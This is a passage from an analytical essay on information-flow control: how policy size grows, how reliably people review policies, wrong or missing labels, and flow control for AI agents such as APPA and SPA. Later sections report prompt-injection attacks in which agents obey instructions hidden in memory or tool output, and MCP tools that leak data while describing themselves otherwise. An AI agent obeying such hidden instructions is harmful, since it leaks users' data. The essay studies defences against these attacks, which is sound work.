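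Meta's tools automate much of the labelling. Before a new annotation takes effect, the software simulates which data flows it would break and suspends enforcement for them. Engineers then work through those flows one at a time. When someone creates a new dataset from protected data and the intention is clear from context, the software may add the annotation itself. The scale would be unmanageable without this help, because Policy Zones controls access to millions of datasets and analyses tens of millions of flows a day, and hundreds of requirements can apply to one flow.

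Meta also had to change the form of its policies. *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (Marsala, 2025) lists a single policy for all purpose-limitation requirements among the early approaches that looked sound but left gaps and led to a redesign. Meta says its first annotations combined the rules of several requirements, and they conflicted in ways that were hard to resolve when data from different requirements came together. Engineers now label what the data is and keep the rules for each requirement separate.

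The first policy language was also too expressive. It could describe most of the subtle cases, so engineers didn't need to reclassify flows, but they found it very difficult to understand why the system had blocked something. Meta replaced it with readable labels that have no hierarchy, and now handles the subtle cases through reclassification. In the earlier sum, this reduced P, the size of the policy, and increased D, the exceptions that somebody has to judge. Depending on the annotation, a reclassification may rely on a privacy-preserving transformation, another privacy system, or routine review by human experts. The simpler policy is probably an improvement for the engineers who use it every day, but measuring the review burden by the policy alone would miss the judgements that moved into reclassification. Meta doesn't say how many reclassifications there are.

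Meta's engineers regard much of this as unfinished. *Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025), a talk by one of them, lists four challenges in the design: translating privacy restrictions into code, avoiding label creep, keeping annotations consistent across different systems, and managing reclassification. Some programs in Meta's data warehouse are also too opaque for Policy Zones to follow, and for these the company has gone back to physically separating data for different purposes.

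### Tens of thousands of rules in SELinux

SELinux is a part of the Linux operating system that labels every process and file and refuses any access that no rule allows. It mostly controls which process may open what, and its rules don't track data through a program's calculations, so it isn't information-flow control in the full sense. But it does show what can happen to a policy that many people write and extend by hand over the years. A typical rule in SEAndroid, the version for Android phones, is:

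```
allow untrusted_app app_data_file: file {open read};
```

It is easy to understand a single SELinux rule, such as one that lets any process labelled `untrusted_app` open and read any ordinary file labelled `app_data_file`. But *Policy Description Language for Authorization using Logic-Based Programming* (2026) reports that even the simplified policy that SELinux installs by default for individual users has nearly 40,000 lines of such rules, and describes writing rules in this much detail as extremely difficult for people.

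The size of a policy depends on whether one counts source lines or compiled rules. A printout in Red Hat's *Information Gathering Tools* shows a compiled policy with 262,796 allow rules. The source text is much shorter, because one line can cover many cases with brackets or a group name, and the compiler expands it into separate rules. The same policy has 3,001 types, which are the labels for processes and objects, and about 550 of them are for processes. That makes about 1.65 million pairs of a process label and a type, an extreme case of the s × d problem.

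*An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* (2018) expanded the rules in Android's policy into the individual permissions they grant and found that the policy's complexity had grown exponentially since Android adopted it. It concluded that the rules had become hard to understand and configure properly. Allow rules can also overlap, so deleting one doesn't withdraw a permission if another rule still grants it.

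Phone manufacturers then add rules for their own features. In *SEPAL*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021) collected 595,236 such additions from 774 versions of Android by 72 manufacturers. They trained a classifier on Google's official policy and used it to flag additions that looked risky or unnecessary. After expanding the rules into individual permissions, they classified about 8% as suspect in Android 7 and nearly 18% in Android 9. A rule that departs from Google's pattern isn't necessarily dangerous, and Yu and colleagues say there is no clear standard for when a rule is too permissive. But they showed that some were harmful, and in one attack they gained control of a phone's screen-lock password.

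Their examples also show that reading the rules one at a time isn't enough. A storage driver in some phones had a serious flaw, but Google's policy let only one system process reach it. Several manufacturers added two rules that together opened another route to the driver, through the process that manages the phone's radio and then through a second service. A reviewer could have seen the danger only by connecting the two rules and knowing that they led to the driver.

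In another case, the meaning of a rule changed while its text stayed the same. The rule lets every process in a group called `hal_audio` control the audio device. On some phones, the manufacturer had also put processes that handle the infrared transmitter into that group, so they gained the same access. A reviewer would have to check the group's definition to notice the change, because the rule itself is identical to Google's original.

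SEAndroid also has a second kind of rule that may be better suited to human review. A `neverallow` rule specifies an access that must never be possible, and the compiler stops if any allow rule contradicts it. *Virtual Reality, Real Problems* (2025) tracked both kinds of rule through successive software versions for virtual-reality headsets from Meta and Pico. The number of allow rules grew gradually. There were far fewer `neverallow` rules, and their number stayed stable except for one increase when a headset moved to a newer version of Android. A reviewer can read the `neverallow` rules carefully and let the compiler check the allow rules against them.

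However, this works only if the prohibitions stay in place. Pico had removed several of them for untrusted apps, and its policy let those apps read property files, which usually contain identifiers that could help someone track a device. The finished file doesn't show what was deleted, so the reviewer has to compare each version with the one before.

### What makes the reading grow

SELinux is a poor guide to how policies will grow in most applications, because its policy covers every program on a machine and distinguishes individual operations such as opening and reading. But the difference between SELinux and Atomic comes mainly from how their policies are written, not from code size. Atomic's policy covers one property and refers to categories, so most new code falls under it without a new rule. SELinux denies everything by default and names particular programs and resources, so someone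 has to add a rule for nearly every new feature that touches the system.

When AI agents write code, the number of labels depends on where they add it. Suppose they made Lemmy ten times as large, or 314,000 lines. If they put the new code behind the existing 72 entry points and reached the database through functions that already have markers, there would still be about 145 marked locations. If the number of entry points also grew tenfold, to 720, and each still needed about two marked locations, there would be about 1,450. That is still less than 0.5% of the lines, but a person would have ten times as many labels to judge. A team can limit the number by giving sensitive data its own types and by sending database accesses and permission checks through a few shared functions, and it could require agents to do the same.

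Growth that comes from outside the code is harder to control. At Meta, teams responsible for the company's public commitments regularly create new data policies. Each new policy can trigger another search through existing datasets and flows, even if nobody has changed the programs that use them.

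## Do people find mistakes in policies more reliably than in code?

However short a policy stays, somebody has to notice when it is wrong. Imagine that the clinic replaces its "secret" label with a list of permitted readers, and writes this rule for laboratory results:

```
readers of lab_results:
    doctors
    nurses
    lab_staff
    nobody else
```

Most reviewers who know the clinic would approve it. But the members of each group are in another file, which contains these two lines:

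```
lab_staff         = Lena, Tom, equipment_support
equipment_support = Omar, Victor
```

Omar looks after the clinic's machines. Victor works for the company that makes the blood analyser and visits twice a year to service it. Someone added `equipment_support` to `lab_staff` so that the technicians could see the laboratory's booking calendar. Since then, Victor has been able to read every patient's results, and the checker allows it because he counts as a permitted reader.

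A reviewer will discover this by asking a concrete question, such as whether Victor can ever see a patient's result, rather than by rereading the five lines. To answer that question, the reviewer looks up Victor's group, finds that it is inside `lab_staff`, and sees `lab_staff` on the list. A reviewer who has never heard of Victor can ask which readers the clinic doesn't employ. A similar question would have exposed the change to Android's `hal_audio` group, which also changed the rule's meaning without changing its text.

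The word "ever" makes the question harder because anyone who can edit `equipment_support` can add a reader of laboratory results without changing the rule, so the reviewer has to find out who can edit the group. Removing Victor from the group may not stop him from seeing laboratory results if some program declassifies them into a maintenance report that he receives.

### Reading access rules

The clinic might try to fix the problem with a rule that denies access to contractors. That would stop Victor, but also Nina, a nurse on a temporary contract. If someone then adds a rule that allows Nina by name, the two rules conflict, and a reader can't tell from them which one takes precedence.

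In *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability* (2009), Reeder, Bauer and colleagues asked participants to give a user called Jana access to a file on a simulated Windows file system. Jana belonged to one group that was allowed to open the file and another that was denied access, and Windows gives the denial precedence in such a conflict. Many participants added a rule that allowed Jana by name and assumed they had finished, but she still had no access because the group's denial overrode the new rule too. Her actual permissions were three clicks away in the standard Windows interface.

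The researchers also tried a convention in which a rule about one person overrides a rule about a group. It raised accuracy by up to 78% on tasks where participants had to change the policy to get the intended result. Participants did better with whichever convention already gave the intended result. They were writing policies rather than reviewing them, but a reviewer has the same difficulty, because a rule's effect depends on a convention that isn't written in it. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on access-control policies, likewise warns that administrators may misunderstand how rules combine if they can't see the permissions users get through groups.

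In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) tested 41 graduate students and current or former software engineers as reviewers. The participants reported moderate experience with AWS, Amazon's cloud service. An AWS policy permits a request if at least one statement allows it and no statement denies it. This rule is simple, but people can combine statements in confusing ways. In one of the paper's examples, a musician publishes some songs by allowing access to every file and then denying access to every file not on a list.

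In the first task, participants read a policy with several narrow statements and one broad statement that opened all of a company's storage. Only 25 of the 41 correctly listed everything the policy allowed, and 29 could name one exposed location outside the folder for reports. In the second task, they compared two versions of a policy and listed which locations had become accessible and which no longer were. The two versions had different wording but identical effects, so the right answer was "none" both times. Eighteen people answered correctly about the additions and 16 about the removals, so most people reported changes that hadn't happened, although they knew they were auditing a policy for security.

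### Reading rules about time

Some rules also have to deal with time, such as the poker program's requirement that a player's key stay secret until the game is over. A standard notation for such requirements is linear temporal logic, or LTL, in which one could write:

```
key_secret until game_over
```

This rule looks like English, but it also requires that the game eventually end. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) found that people often miss this requirement. In its main surveys, about half of one class of 57 students showed the misunderstanding, as did nine of 11 students in a later group and two of 29 researchers who had worked with LTL before. Other participants thought that the first condition must stop being true when the second becomes true. On that reading, the rule would force the player to reveal the key at the end of the game, but it only permits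 this.

When participants translated short formulas into English, the students got 23% to 24% wrong and the researchers 15%. Both groups did worse when translating English into formulas, with the students getting 47% wrong and the researchers 28%. This is moderately encouraging for review, because reviewers mostly read formulas rather than write them.

However, reviewers may overlook the most common writing mistake, which is leaving out the word "always". Without it, a formula applies only to the first moment. Readers tended to assume an "always" or "eventually" that wasn't there. An author could therefore forget the word and a reviewer could supply it without noticing, so both would agree on a rule that the checker applies only when the program starts.

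Translating a formula is also easier than judging whether it is the right one. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested the harder task with 62 adults, some from research groups that work on formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) and others from the public. Participants saw a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a short set of rules for the blue team, written in a logic related to LTL. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey them.

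Each person judged 30 cases and got 45% right on average. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants usually recognized valid rules but usually missed it when the rules permitted a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped once they found one winning plan. Someone reviewing the clinic's rule could make the same mistake by checking only that doctors can read the results.

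Translating the symbols into English did not significantly improve accuracy, although participants preferred the English version. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The rules were short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

These results probably exaggerate the difficulty of reading a flow policy. Many of the participants had never used such a notation, and reasoning about every possible plan in a game is harder than reading a list of permitted readers. Siu and colleagues don't apply their figures to real-world work. But they also looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people can understand temporal logic specifications, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

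### Finding security flaws in code

Code reviewers miss a lot too. In *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 people, most of them experienced developers, reviewed 160 lines of Java code that registered users on a website. The code had two security flaws. If the database reported an error, the program logged the failed command, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

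Of the 33 people who received no special instructions, only one noticed the password in the log, and that person worked at a bank that sent warnings about this problem. When the researchers asked another 41 people to look for security problems, 19 noticed the password. Seven people in the first group found the MD5 flaw, compared with 25 in the second. The researchers gave two other groups the same request and a security checklist, which had either 22 general questions or seven chosen for this code. Both checklists covered the two flaws, but neither group did significantly better than the people who were only asked to look for security problems.

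If the password had a secret label and the log accepted only public data, a flow checker would reject the code even if all 150 reviewers missed the leak. The reviewers would have to confirm those two labels instead. A checker wouldn't catch the MD5 flaw, since weak hashing doesn't break a flow rule by itself. If the program had to declassify the hashed password, a person would review that line but would still need to know that MD5 is weak.

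Reviewers are also much more likely to find a familiar kind of flaw. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), 146 people reviewed code for managing employees' holidays. One version put text from a user directly into a database command, so an attacker could change what the command did. This is SQL injection, a textbook flaw, and 52 of 80 reviewers found it. The other version accepted a number from the user without checking whether it was negative, which let employees gain an unfair advantage. Only 14 of 66 reviewers found that flaw.

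The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was. Those who had missed it could look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and seven more found the missing check, but 60 of the 146 never found the flaw in their version.

Integrity labels would help with both flaws. If the database command and the holiday calculation accepted only trusted data, the programmer would have to endorse the user's input first, which would show the reviewer where to look. But an endorsement that checked only whether the input was a number would still let negative values through, and the reviewer would have to notice that.

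### Reviewing code written by AI

The 2021 and 2022 experiments don't show whether people review AI-written code differently. For *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries who had experience with AI-written pull requests. Each answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes.

Nearly 65% said they start with less trust in an AI-written change. They place less weight on the author's track record, the author's familiarity with the code, and test coverage. For AI-written changes, 55.2% count their own reasoning through critical cases as enough evidence to approve, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. When some doubt remains, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. They also said they give higher priority to inspecting the tests, checking how the change fits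 the rest of the project, and running the code themselves.

These survey answers are self-reported, and an experiment on behaviour is less reassuring. Rahman and his co-authors summarise a study by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept small code revisions. Telling developers that a revision came from AI had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but more complex code made them more likely to accept incorrect revisions. The survey and the experiment don't necessarily conflict, since reviewing a whole pull request is a different task from judging a single revision. But the extra caution people reported in the survey may not lead them to find more flaws.

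If reviewers have to reason through the critical cases themselves, a policy could save them some work by stating which flows are unacceptable, which they would otherwise have to infer from the code. Whoever made the change would still need to explain it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), apparently based on the same respondents, uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work that reviewers take on when a change arrives without a rationale, evidence of testing, or a clear owner. Policies can have this problem too. For example, the line that puts `equipment_support` inside `lab_staff` has no stated reason, so a reviewer who wants to delete it can't tell what would stop working.

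### Comparing the figures

Without a tool, the AWS reviewers got between 39% and 71% of the answers right, depending on the question. Code reviewers who knew to look for security problems found 46% of the password leaks and 61% of the MD5 flaws. The difference between these two sets of numbers does not measure the advantage of reading policies over code.

The AWS participants answered a specific question about what a policy allowed, whereas the code reviewers had to decide what to look for and weren't told to check what goes into an error log. When two AWS policies had the same effect, participants who made mistakes reported changes that didn't exist, which would waste time but wouldn't leak anything. The figures for code count only missed flaws, so a reviewer who found the password leak would count as a success even if they also raised ten false alarms.

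The comparison also depends on which code reviewers are the baseline. People who read a security policy already know to look for security problems, so a fair comparison of ability would use code reviewers who were told to do the same, and 46% of them found the password leak. But ordinary code reviewers often concentrate on whether the program works and is easy to maintain. Without the instruction, 3% of reviewers found the leak, which may be closer to the starting point for a company considering a separate policy review. Much of the company's gain might then come from having someone think about security at all, which it could also achieve by asking its code reviewers to do so.

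A direct test would start with one program that contains a leak. One group would review the code, and the other would review the program's labels, policy and release points, where the leak would appear as a wrong label or a careless declassification. Both groups would have the same training and time, and would also review correct versions so that the researchers could count false alarms. None of these studies made that comparison, so they don't establish that people find mistakes in flow policies more reliably than in code.

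### Asking questions of a policy

The case for policies is stronger when reviewers have a tool to help them. Vatsa and colleagues built PolicySummarizer, which summarizes all the requests an AWS policy allows as a short pattern and can also describe how two policies differ. When the 41 participants repeated their tasks with it, all correctly listed what the first policy allowed. When comparing two policies, 39 correctly answered that no locations had been added and 38 that none had been removed.

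Everyone had already tried the same questions without the tool, so repetition probably explains some of the improvement. Vatsa and colleagues estimated that with repetition alone, about 33 people would have answered the first question correctly, and 28 or 29 would have got the comparison right. The tool therefore seems to have helped considerably, though six people using it still couldn't name an exposed location outside the reports folder.

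At the clinic, a similar tool would expand the groups and list everyone who can read laboratory results, including Victor. The clinic could also save the rule "no contractor may read `lab_results`" as a test and run it whenever someone changes the policy or a group. The test would have failed when someone added `equipment_support` to `lab_staff`, even if nobody remembered that access to the results depended on that group.

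People can also use tools such as Paralegal to answer questions about code, but only after someone has marked what counts as user data or as a permission check. Policies therefore have an advantage partly because people have already written down the intentions that a tool needs.

The reviewer still has to recognise a bad answer. If the clinic's staff list wrongly records Victor as an employee, the saved test will pass, and a reviewer who doesn't know him may not notice anything wrong. People may also ask only questions they expect the policy to answer correctly, such as whether doctors can read the results. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people examples of the behaviour that a specification permits. For the clinic, that could mean displaying "Victor opens a patient's blood test" next to the rule. They recommend testing such aids before claiming that they make specifications easier to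 understand.

Questions like these are most useful for finding policies that are too permissive. Unlike the two overly strict policies in the Paralegal study, the clinic's rule would never make a correct program fail the check. Every program would run normally while Victor had access, so someone would have to look for unexpected readers to notice the mistake.

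## What happens when a label is wrong or missing?

A flow checker can compare labels with one another, but not with the data they describe. It therefore guarantees only that if the labels and library signatures are right, it will block every flow that the policy forbids. The clinic's checker met this guarantee even while Victor was reading patients' results, because the list of permitted readers included him.

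To make the condition exact, let λ(s) be the label that someone declared for a source s, and τ(s) the label its data ought to have. For a sink k, let λ(k) be the declared label and τ(k) the most restricted data that it should really receive. For every flow from s to k, the checker ensures that λ(s) ⊑ λ(k). What people want is τ(s) ⊑ τ(k), and they get it if

τ(s) ⊑ λ(s) ⊑ λ(k) ⊑ τ(k)

The checker establishes only that data flows between sources and sinks as their labels allow, so people have to make sure those labels are right. Data can leak if a source label is too low or a sink label is too high. The opposite errors don't cause leaks, but they may block useful work. Similarly, a function's signature must declare a label for the result that is at least as high as the labels of the data the result depends on.

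A proof of noninterference protects secret data only if the labels are correct. The proof compares two runs of a program that have the same public data. If someone labels the output of `read_lab` public, the laboratory results count as public data and are therefore the same in both runs. A program that prints every patient's result on the website then satisfies the theorem, because it prints the same results both times.

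A missing label can also make a program look easier to review. Two of the poker program's 14 declassifications release the player's secret shuffle. If the programmers had forgotten to label the shuffle as secret, they wouldn't have needed those two declassifications, and the compiler would have let the program send the shuffle to the opponent before the first deal.

### A signature that omitted a side effect

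The faulty signature that came with Jif was for `System.arraycopy`, a standard Java function that copies values from one array (a numbered list) into another. With the clinic's data and simplified labels, the leak looks like this:

```
int{secret}[] results
int{public}[] web_page
System.arraycopy(results, 0, web_page, 0, results.length)
```

The last line copies all the values in `results` into `web_page`. Jif would have rejected a loop that copied the same values one at a time, but it accepted this call:

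1. Java supplies `arraycopy` as compiled code, so Jif doesn't inspect what the function does and relies on its signature.
2. A signature can include a begin-label, which is a lower bound on the labels of anything the function changes. Jif rejects a call if the pc (the label for the current point in the program) is higher than the begin-label, because the change could then reveal secret information.
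3. The signature for `arraycopy` had no begin-label. Jif interprets this to mean that the function changes nothing and that code may call it from anywhere.
4. In fact, `arraycopy` changes the contents of the second array. Since the signature didn't declare this side effect, the compiler accepted the call, and the running program would copy the secrets into the public array.

Askarov and Sabelfeld blame the leak on the missing begin-label, and say that whoever writes a signature is responsible for its correctness. A begin-label would have prevented the leak in their example, where the calling method also declared no side effects. It probably wouldn't fix the problem completely, because it limits when the copying may happen but doesn't compare the labels of the two arrays' contents.

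The tools that AI agents call can have the same problem. Many agents find and use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, and rely on each tool's own description. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) gives the example of a tool that is described as searching local files by name but also uploads the search text to a remote server. Someone who labelled this tool from its description would see no reason to restrict what the agent searches for. The agent could then disclose a patient's name by searching for the patient's file.

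Other tools declare very little. MCP allows developers to add safety annotations, such as whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it. These would help someone write flow labels, though they aren't flow labels themselves. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random and managed to start 195, which offered 2,766 tools. Of these tools, 58.8% had no annotations. On every server with tools, either all of the tools had annotations or none did, so the omissions seem to reflect each developer's general practice rather than occasional forgetfulness.

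Two other counts gave very different figures. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools, leaving 82% without any. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), a census of 98,291 tools on remote servers, found no annotations on 26.0% of them. Afsar tested only servers that run on the user's own computer, which may explain part of the difference. In the census, 39.9% of tools had the same combination of annotations. Many of those annotations may be accurate, but the researchers didn't call any tools, so they couldn't check.

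### Why loose labels last

If someone labels the clinic's opening hours secret, the checker will keep them off the website, and a receptionist will probably complain the same day. But no program will fail if someone labels the laboratory results public, just as none failed while Victor had access.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described this asymmetry in a 1975 paper, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles* for a computer security course. They explained that people quickly detect a mistake that refuses access but may not notice one that allows it, because normal use doesn't include attempts to get in by improper routes. They therefore thought that protection mechanisms needed techniques such as line-by-line inspection.

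Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023), in *Multiview*, report the same pattern in system administration. Users tell administrators when the system denies them access but rarely notice or complain about excess permissions. Fixing a denial can also make the system less secure. They cite research on real cases, apparently *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017), in which the fix introduced a security misconfiguration 38.1% of the time. They also describe an online discussion about a web server that was refusing a legitimate request, where the most popular answer was to turn off the server's access control completely.

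This is enough to work out what happens to labels if only complaints trigger changes. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 labels, of which 100 are too strict and 20 are too loose. People eventually complain about all 100 strict labels, and administrators loosen them. If 38% of those repairs go too far, as in the access-control cases, the organisation will have

20 + 0.38 × 100 = 58

loose labels and no strict ones. The number of wrong labels will have fallen from 120 to 58 and the complaints will have stopped, but almost three times as many labels will be able to leak data. New labels will add to the total in the same way.

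Better repairs would slow the growth in loose labels. Shen and colleagues gave five real access problems to 11 professionals and nine graduate students. Without help, 44.0% of the participants' repairs were insecure, compared with 2.0% when they used Multiview, a tool that suggests several narrow changes and shows what else each would allow. If only 2% of repairs went too far, the organisation would have 22 loose labels instead of 58. However, 20 of those would be the original loose labels, which nobody had complained about.

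A missing rule can make a system seem more useful. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) compared their flow-control system for AI agents, also called APPA, with configurations they built from Microsoft's published mechanisms. One configuration had no check on information passing from the agent's stored memory to the user. Under standard prompts, it completed all 150 runs of the memory tasks, while APPA completed 71. But when the prompts encouraged agents to follow instructions hidden in the material they read, 103 of 150 memory attacks succeeded against that configuration and none succeeded against APPA. Kravchenko and colleagues chose the rules for both systems, so the results don't show how Microsoft's mechanisms perform in general, but they do show that leaving one path unchecked can let many attacks through.

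### Errors in firewalls and cloud accounts

Studies of firewalls, which allow or block network traffic according to a list of rules, give some idea of how often people get security rules wrong. *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Avishai Wool, 2004) checked 37 sets of rules from 2000 and 2001 for 12 kinds of error. Nine of the 12 appeared in more than half of the firewalls, and almost 80% of the firewalls allowed any type of service to enter from outside. Only one firewall had just a single error.

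Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated the work with 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, checking firewalls from two manufacturers for 36 kinds of error. More than 60% of the firewalls had a rule that allowed any service to any destination, and 42% allowed inbound traffic to Microsoft services that many internet worms had used to spread.

Both studies found more errors in more complex configurations. In the second, Wool measured complexity mainly by the number of rules, network connections and named network objects, and estimated that

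errors ≈ 8 log₁₀(complexity) − 10

A configuration with a complexity of 1,000 would have about 14 of the 36 errors, and one with a complexity of 10,000 would have about 22. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because a longer list has more chances to contain each kind of error. In the first study, all the firewalls with three errors or fewer were very simple, but two equally simple ones had at least six.

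When people grant permissions to cloud accounts and seldom remove them, most of those permissions can go unused. Microsoft (2021) studied more than 150 organisations and found that over 90% of identities (accounts for people or programs) used less than 5% of their permissions. Microsoft's later *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that 1% of granted permissions were in use. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions, and finds that 96% of the permissions went unused over 90 days.

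These figures are not error rates for flow labels. Wool's firewalls came from organisations willing to pay for an audit, so they may have been worse than average. He also judged them by general security guidelines without knowing what each organisation intended. The cloud figures come from companies that sell products for managing permissions. An unused permission also isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone may need it for a task that comes up once a year.

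People might make fewer mistakes with flow labels because the checker works out most of them. But a wrong label on a source affects its data and everything that programs derive from it, whereas a wrong firewall rule opens one route. The analogy is strongest in how people discover mistakes. In all these systems, they notice when a rule blocks their work but have to look for one that allows too much.

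### Restrictive defaults

An organisation can make forgotten labels show up as problems by giving unlabelled data the strictest label. In the clinic's lattice, an unlabelled source would be secret and untrusted, and an unlabelled sink would accept only data that is public and trusted. The outer steps of the chain τ(s) ⊑ λ(s) ⊑ λ(k) ⊑ τ(k) then hold automatically for any source or sink that people forget to label. Jif had the opposite default for begin-labels, where a missing label meant that the function had no side effects.

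Defaults matter because people often don't change them. For example, one type of AI resource in Microsoft's Azure cloud comes with long-lived access keys already created, and Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 97% of Azure organisations keep this default.

But a safer default may not correct existing settings. Wool's first study covered 37 sets of rules. Newer versions of one manufacturer's software included changes that could prevent five of the 12 errors, but the average fell only from 9.63 errors with older versions to 7.17 with newer ones. Wool thought the most likely reason was that organisations had upgraded the software and kept their old rules. In his second study, newer versions made no significant difference.

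Strict defaults also lead to more complaints, and so more repairs. If all 120 mistakes in the earlier example had started out too strict and 38% of repairs still went too far, the organisation would end up with 46 loose labels instead of 58. Most of the possible improvement would have to come from more careful repairs.

Strict flow control can also block legitimate tasks. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) tested a system that checks an AI agent's entire plan before carrying it out. Turning on flow control reduced the agent's completion rate on benchmark tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many legitimate plans used untrusted data in actions that required trusted data. In practice, blocking tasks like these would create pressure to approve actions or grant exceptions.

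Refusing access isn't always safe. Massacci, a researcher at the University of Trento, argues that Saltzer and Schroeder could treat it as safe because they assumed that systems exist to let people use information. If a doctor needs a blood test result to treat an emergency patient, refusing access could do more harm than a leak.

### Labels from schemas and sources

People make fewer labelling mistakes if they have fewer labels to write. One way to do this is to derive labels from a database's schema, which describes its fields and the type of data each one holds. Sesame's column policies already work this way, since one policy covers every value in a column. Software could also suggest labels for new columns based on their names and types.

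A schema describes the form of data better than its meaning. A text column called `notes` might contain parking instructions for one patient and a diagnosis for another. APPA has a similar limit when it uses schemas to control what an agent learns from untrusted material. To keep a web page's text out of the main conversation, the agent can read the page in a temporary branch that returns only values in a fixed format, such as a ticket number and a severity level. But a malicious page could cause the branch to report "low" for a serious problem, so Kravchenko and colleagues let whoever deploys the system decide whether to trust the value.

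Labelling data only at its source also saves work, and SPA keeps the label when an agent stores the data. If an agent stores a stranger's invoice on Monday and retrieves it on Tuesday to make a payment, the invoice is still labelled untrusted.

A mistake at the source spreads just as reliably. SPA labels the result of a tool call as

λ(result) = λ(inputs) ⊔ λ(tool output)

where the last term is a label that the deployer has declared for the tool. If the inputs are public and trusted, the result's label depends entirely on that declaration. Suppose someone declares that a tool for reading email returns trusted data. Every message, summary and saved note based on the tool's output could then count as trusted. Correcting the declaration would fix the labels on new results, but notes the agent had already saved would presumably keep the wrong ones.

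### Unknown labels in APPA

APPA handles unlabelled tools less disruptively than a restrictive default would. Suppose the clinic gives an agent an unlabelled tool for fetching referral letters. APPA records each letter's label as unknown and lets the agent continue. It keeps track of the label it has established so far and lists the sources whose labels are still unknown. A restrictive default would immediately treat each letter as secret and untrusted, which could block much of the agent's later work.

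The unknown label matters only when the agent tries an action that depends on it, such as sending a summary to a sink with a restricted list of readers. APPA then looks for a *cast*, a function the deployer trusts to assign a label to the source. Each cast has a ceiling, the loosest label it may assign. If the clinic sets the ceiling at "clinic staff", a faulty cast might let a receptionist read a letter meant only for doctors, but it couldn't make the letter public. If no suitable cast exists or the cast fails, APPA blocks the action.

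Kravchenko and colleagues prove that, under this method, any check that passes while some labels are unknown would also pass if every source had its correct label. The proof assumes that no cast assigns a label looser than the correct one. Reviewers can therefore postpone labelling many tools, but they have to read the casts and their ceilings.

This protects against missing labels but not against wrong ones. APPA relies on accurate tool contracts, which declare what each tool returns, does and requires. Kravchenko and colleagues warn that misconfigured contracts can create false assurance. Hurriedly filling in all the missing labels could even make the system less safe, because APPA would stop an unknown value at a sensitive sink but let through one wrongly labelled public. Someone also has to identify the sensitive sinks, because their contracts contain the requirements that trigger the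 check.

No attacks succeeded in 1,320 test runs of APPA. The researchers wrote the policies for those tests, so the result shows how well APPA enforces policies designed for the task, not what happens when those policies contain mistakes.

### Policies for individual tools

More detailed policies can describe what people want more accurately. CaMeL, an earlier design for AI agents, records where each value came from and who may receive it, and each tool can have its own policy based on those records. For example, a payment tool could require the account number to come from a trusted source but accept a description of the purchase from an untrusted one. Girrens and Wang warn that the security guarantee then depends on every policy being correct and complete.

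Getting every policy right becomes harder as the number of tools grows. If an organisation had 100 tools and each tool's policy independently had a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 100 were right would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. One wrong policy wouldn't necessarily cause a leak, but a reviewer couldn't safely skip any policy.

SPA applies the same flow rule to every tool, so the reviewer doesn't have to read separate rules for each. The deployer still has to set four values per tool: the most confidential data it may receive, the least trusted data it may receive, and the confidentiality and integrity of what it returns. For 100 tools, that is 400 values. Each is easier to read than a custom policy, but a wrong one can still block safe work or allow an unsafe action. As future work, Girrens and Wang list finding better ways to infer and audit these values and measuring how well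 SPA works when some of them are wrong.

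## Do blocked tasks bring review back as exceptions and approvals?

A system can have every label right and still block useful work. Suppose the clinic gives an AI agent 20 small jobs for the afternoon. The third is to look up a patient's appointment, and the others include ordering gloves and putting new opening hours on the website. The agent keeps everything it reads in one context, so the label after step t is

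λₜ = λₜ₋₁ ⊔ λ(data read at step t)

A join never lowers a label, so once the agent has read the appointment, steps 3 to 20 all run under the label "secret". Only one of those 18 steps needed a secret. The checker then blocks the agent from publishing the opening hours. If the agent had looked up the appointment last, the first 19 steps would have stayed public.

This is label creep, and it gets worse as tasks get longer. If each step has a 5% chance of reading something secret, the context has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of still being public after 20 steps and about a 5% chance after 60. When a job is blocked because its context is no longer public, somebody has to abandon it, start again with a fresh agent, or make an exception.

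In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) built a simulator with no language model to find out how much a better arrangement of agents can help. It represents a task as up to 20 tool calls, some of which depend on the results of others, and divides the calls among several agents. Some calls bring in sensitive data. An agent that makes such a call, uses its result or just passes it on keeps the sensitive label from then on, and the simulator allows no declassification.

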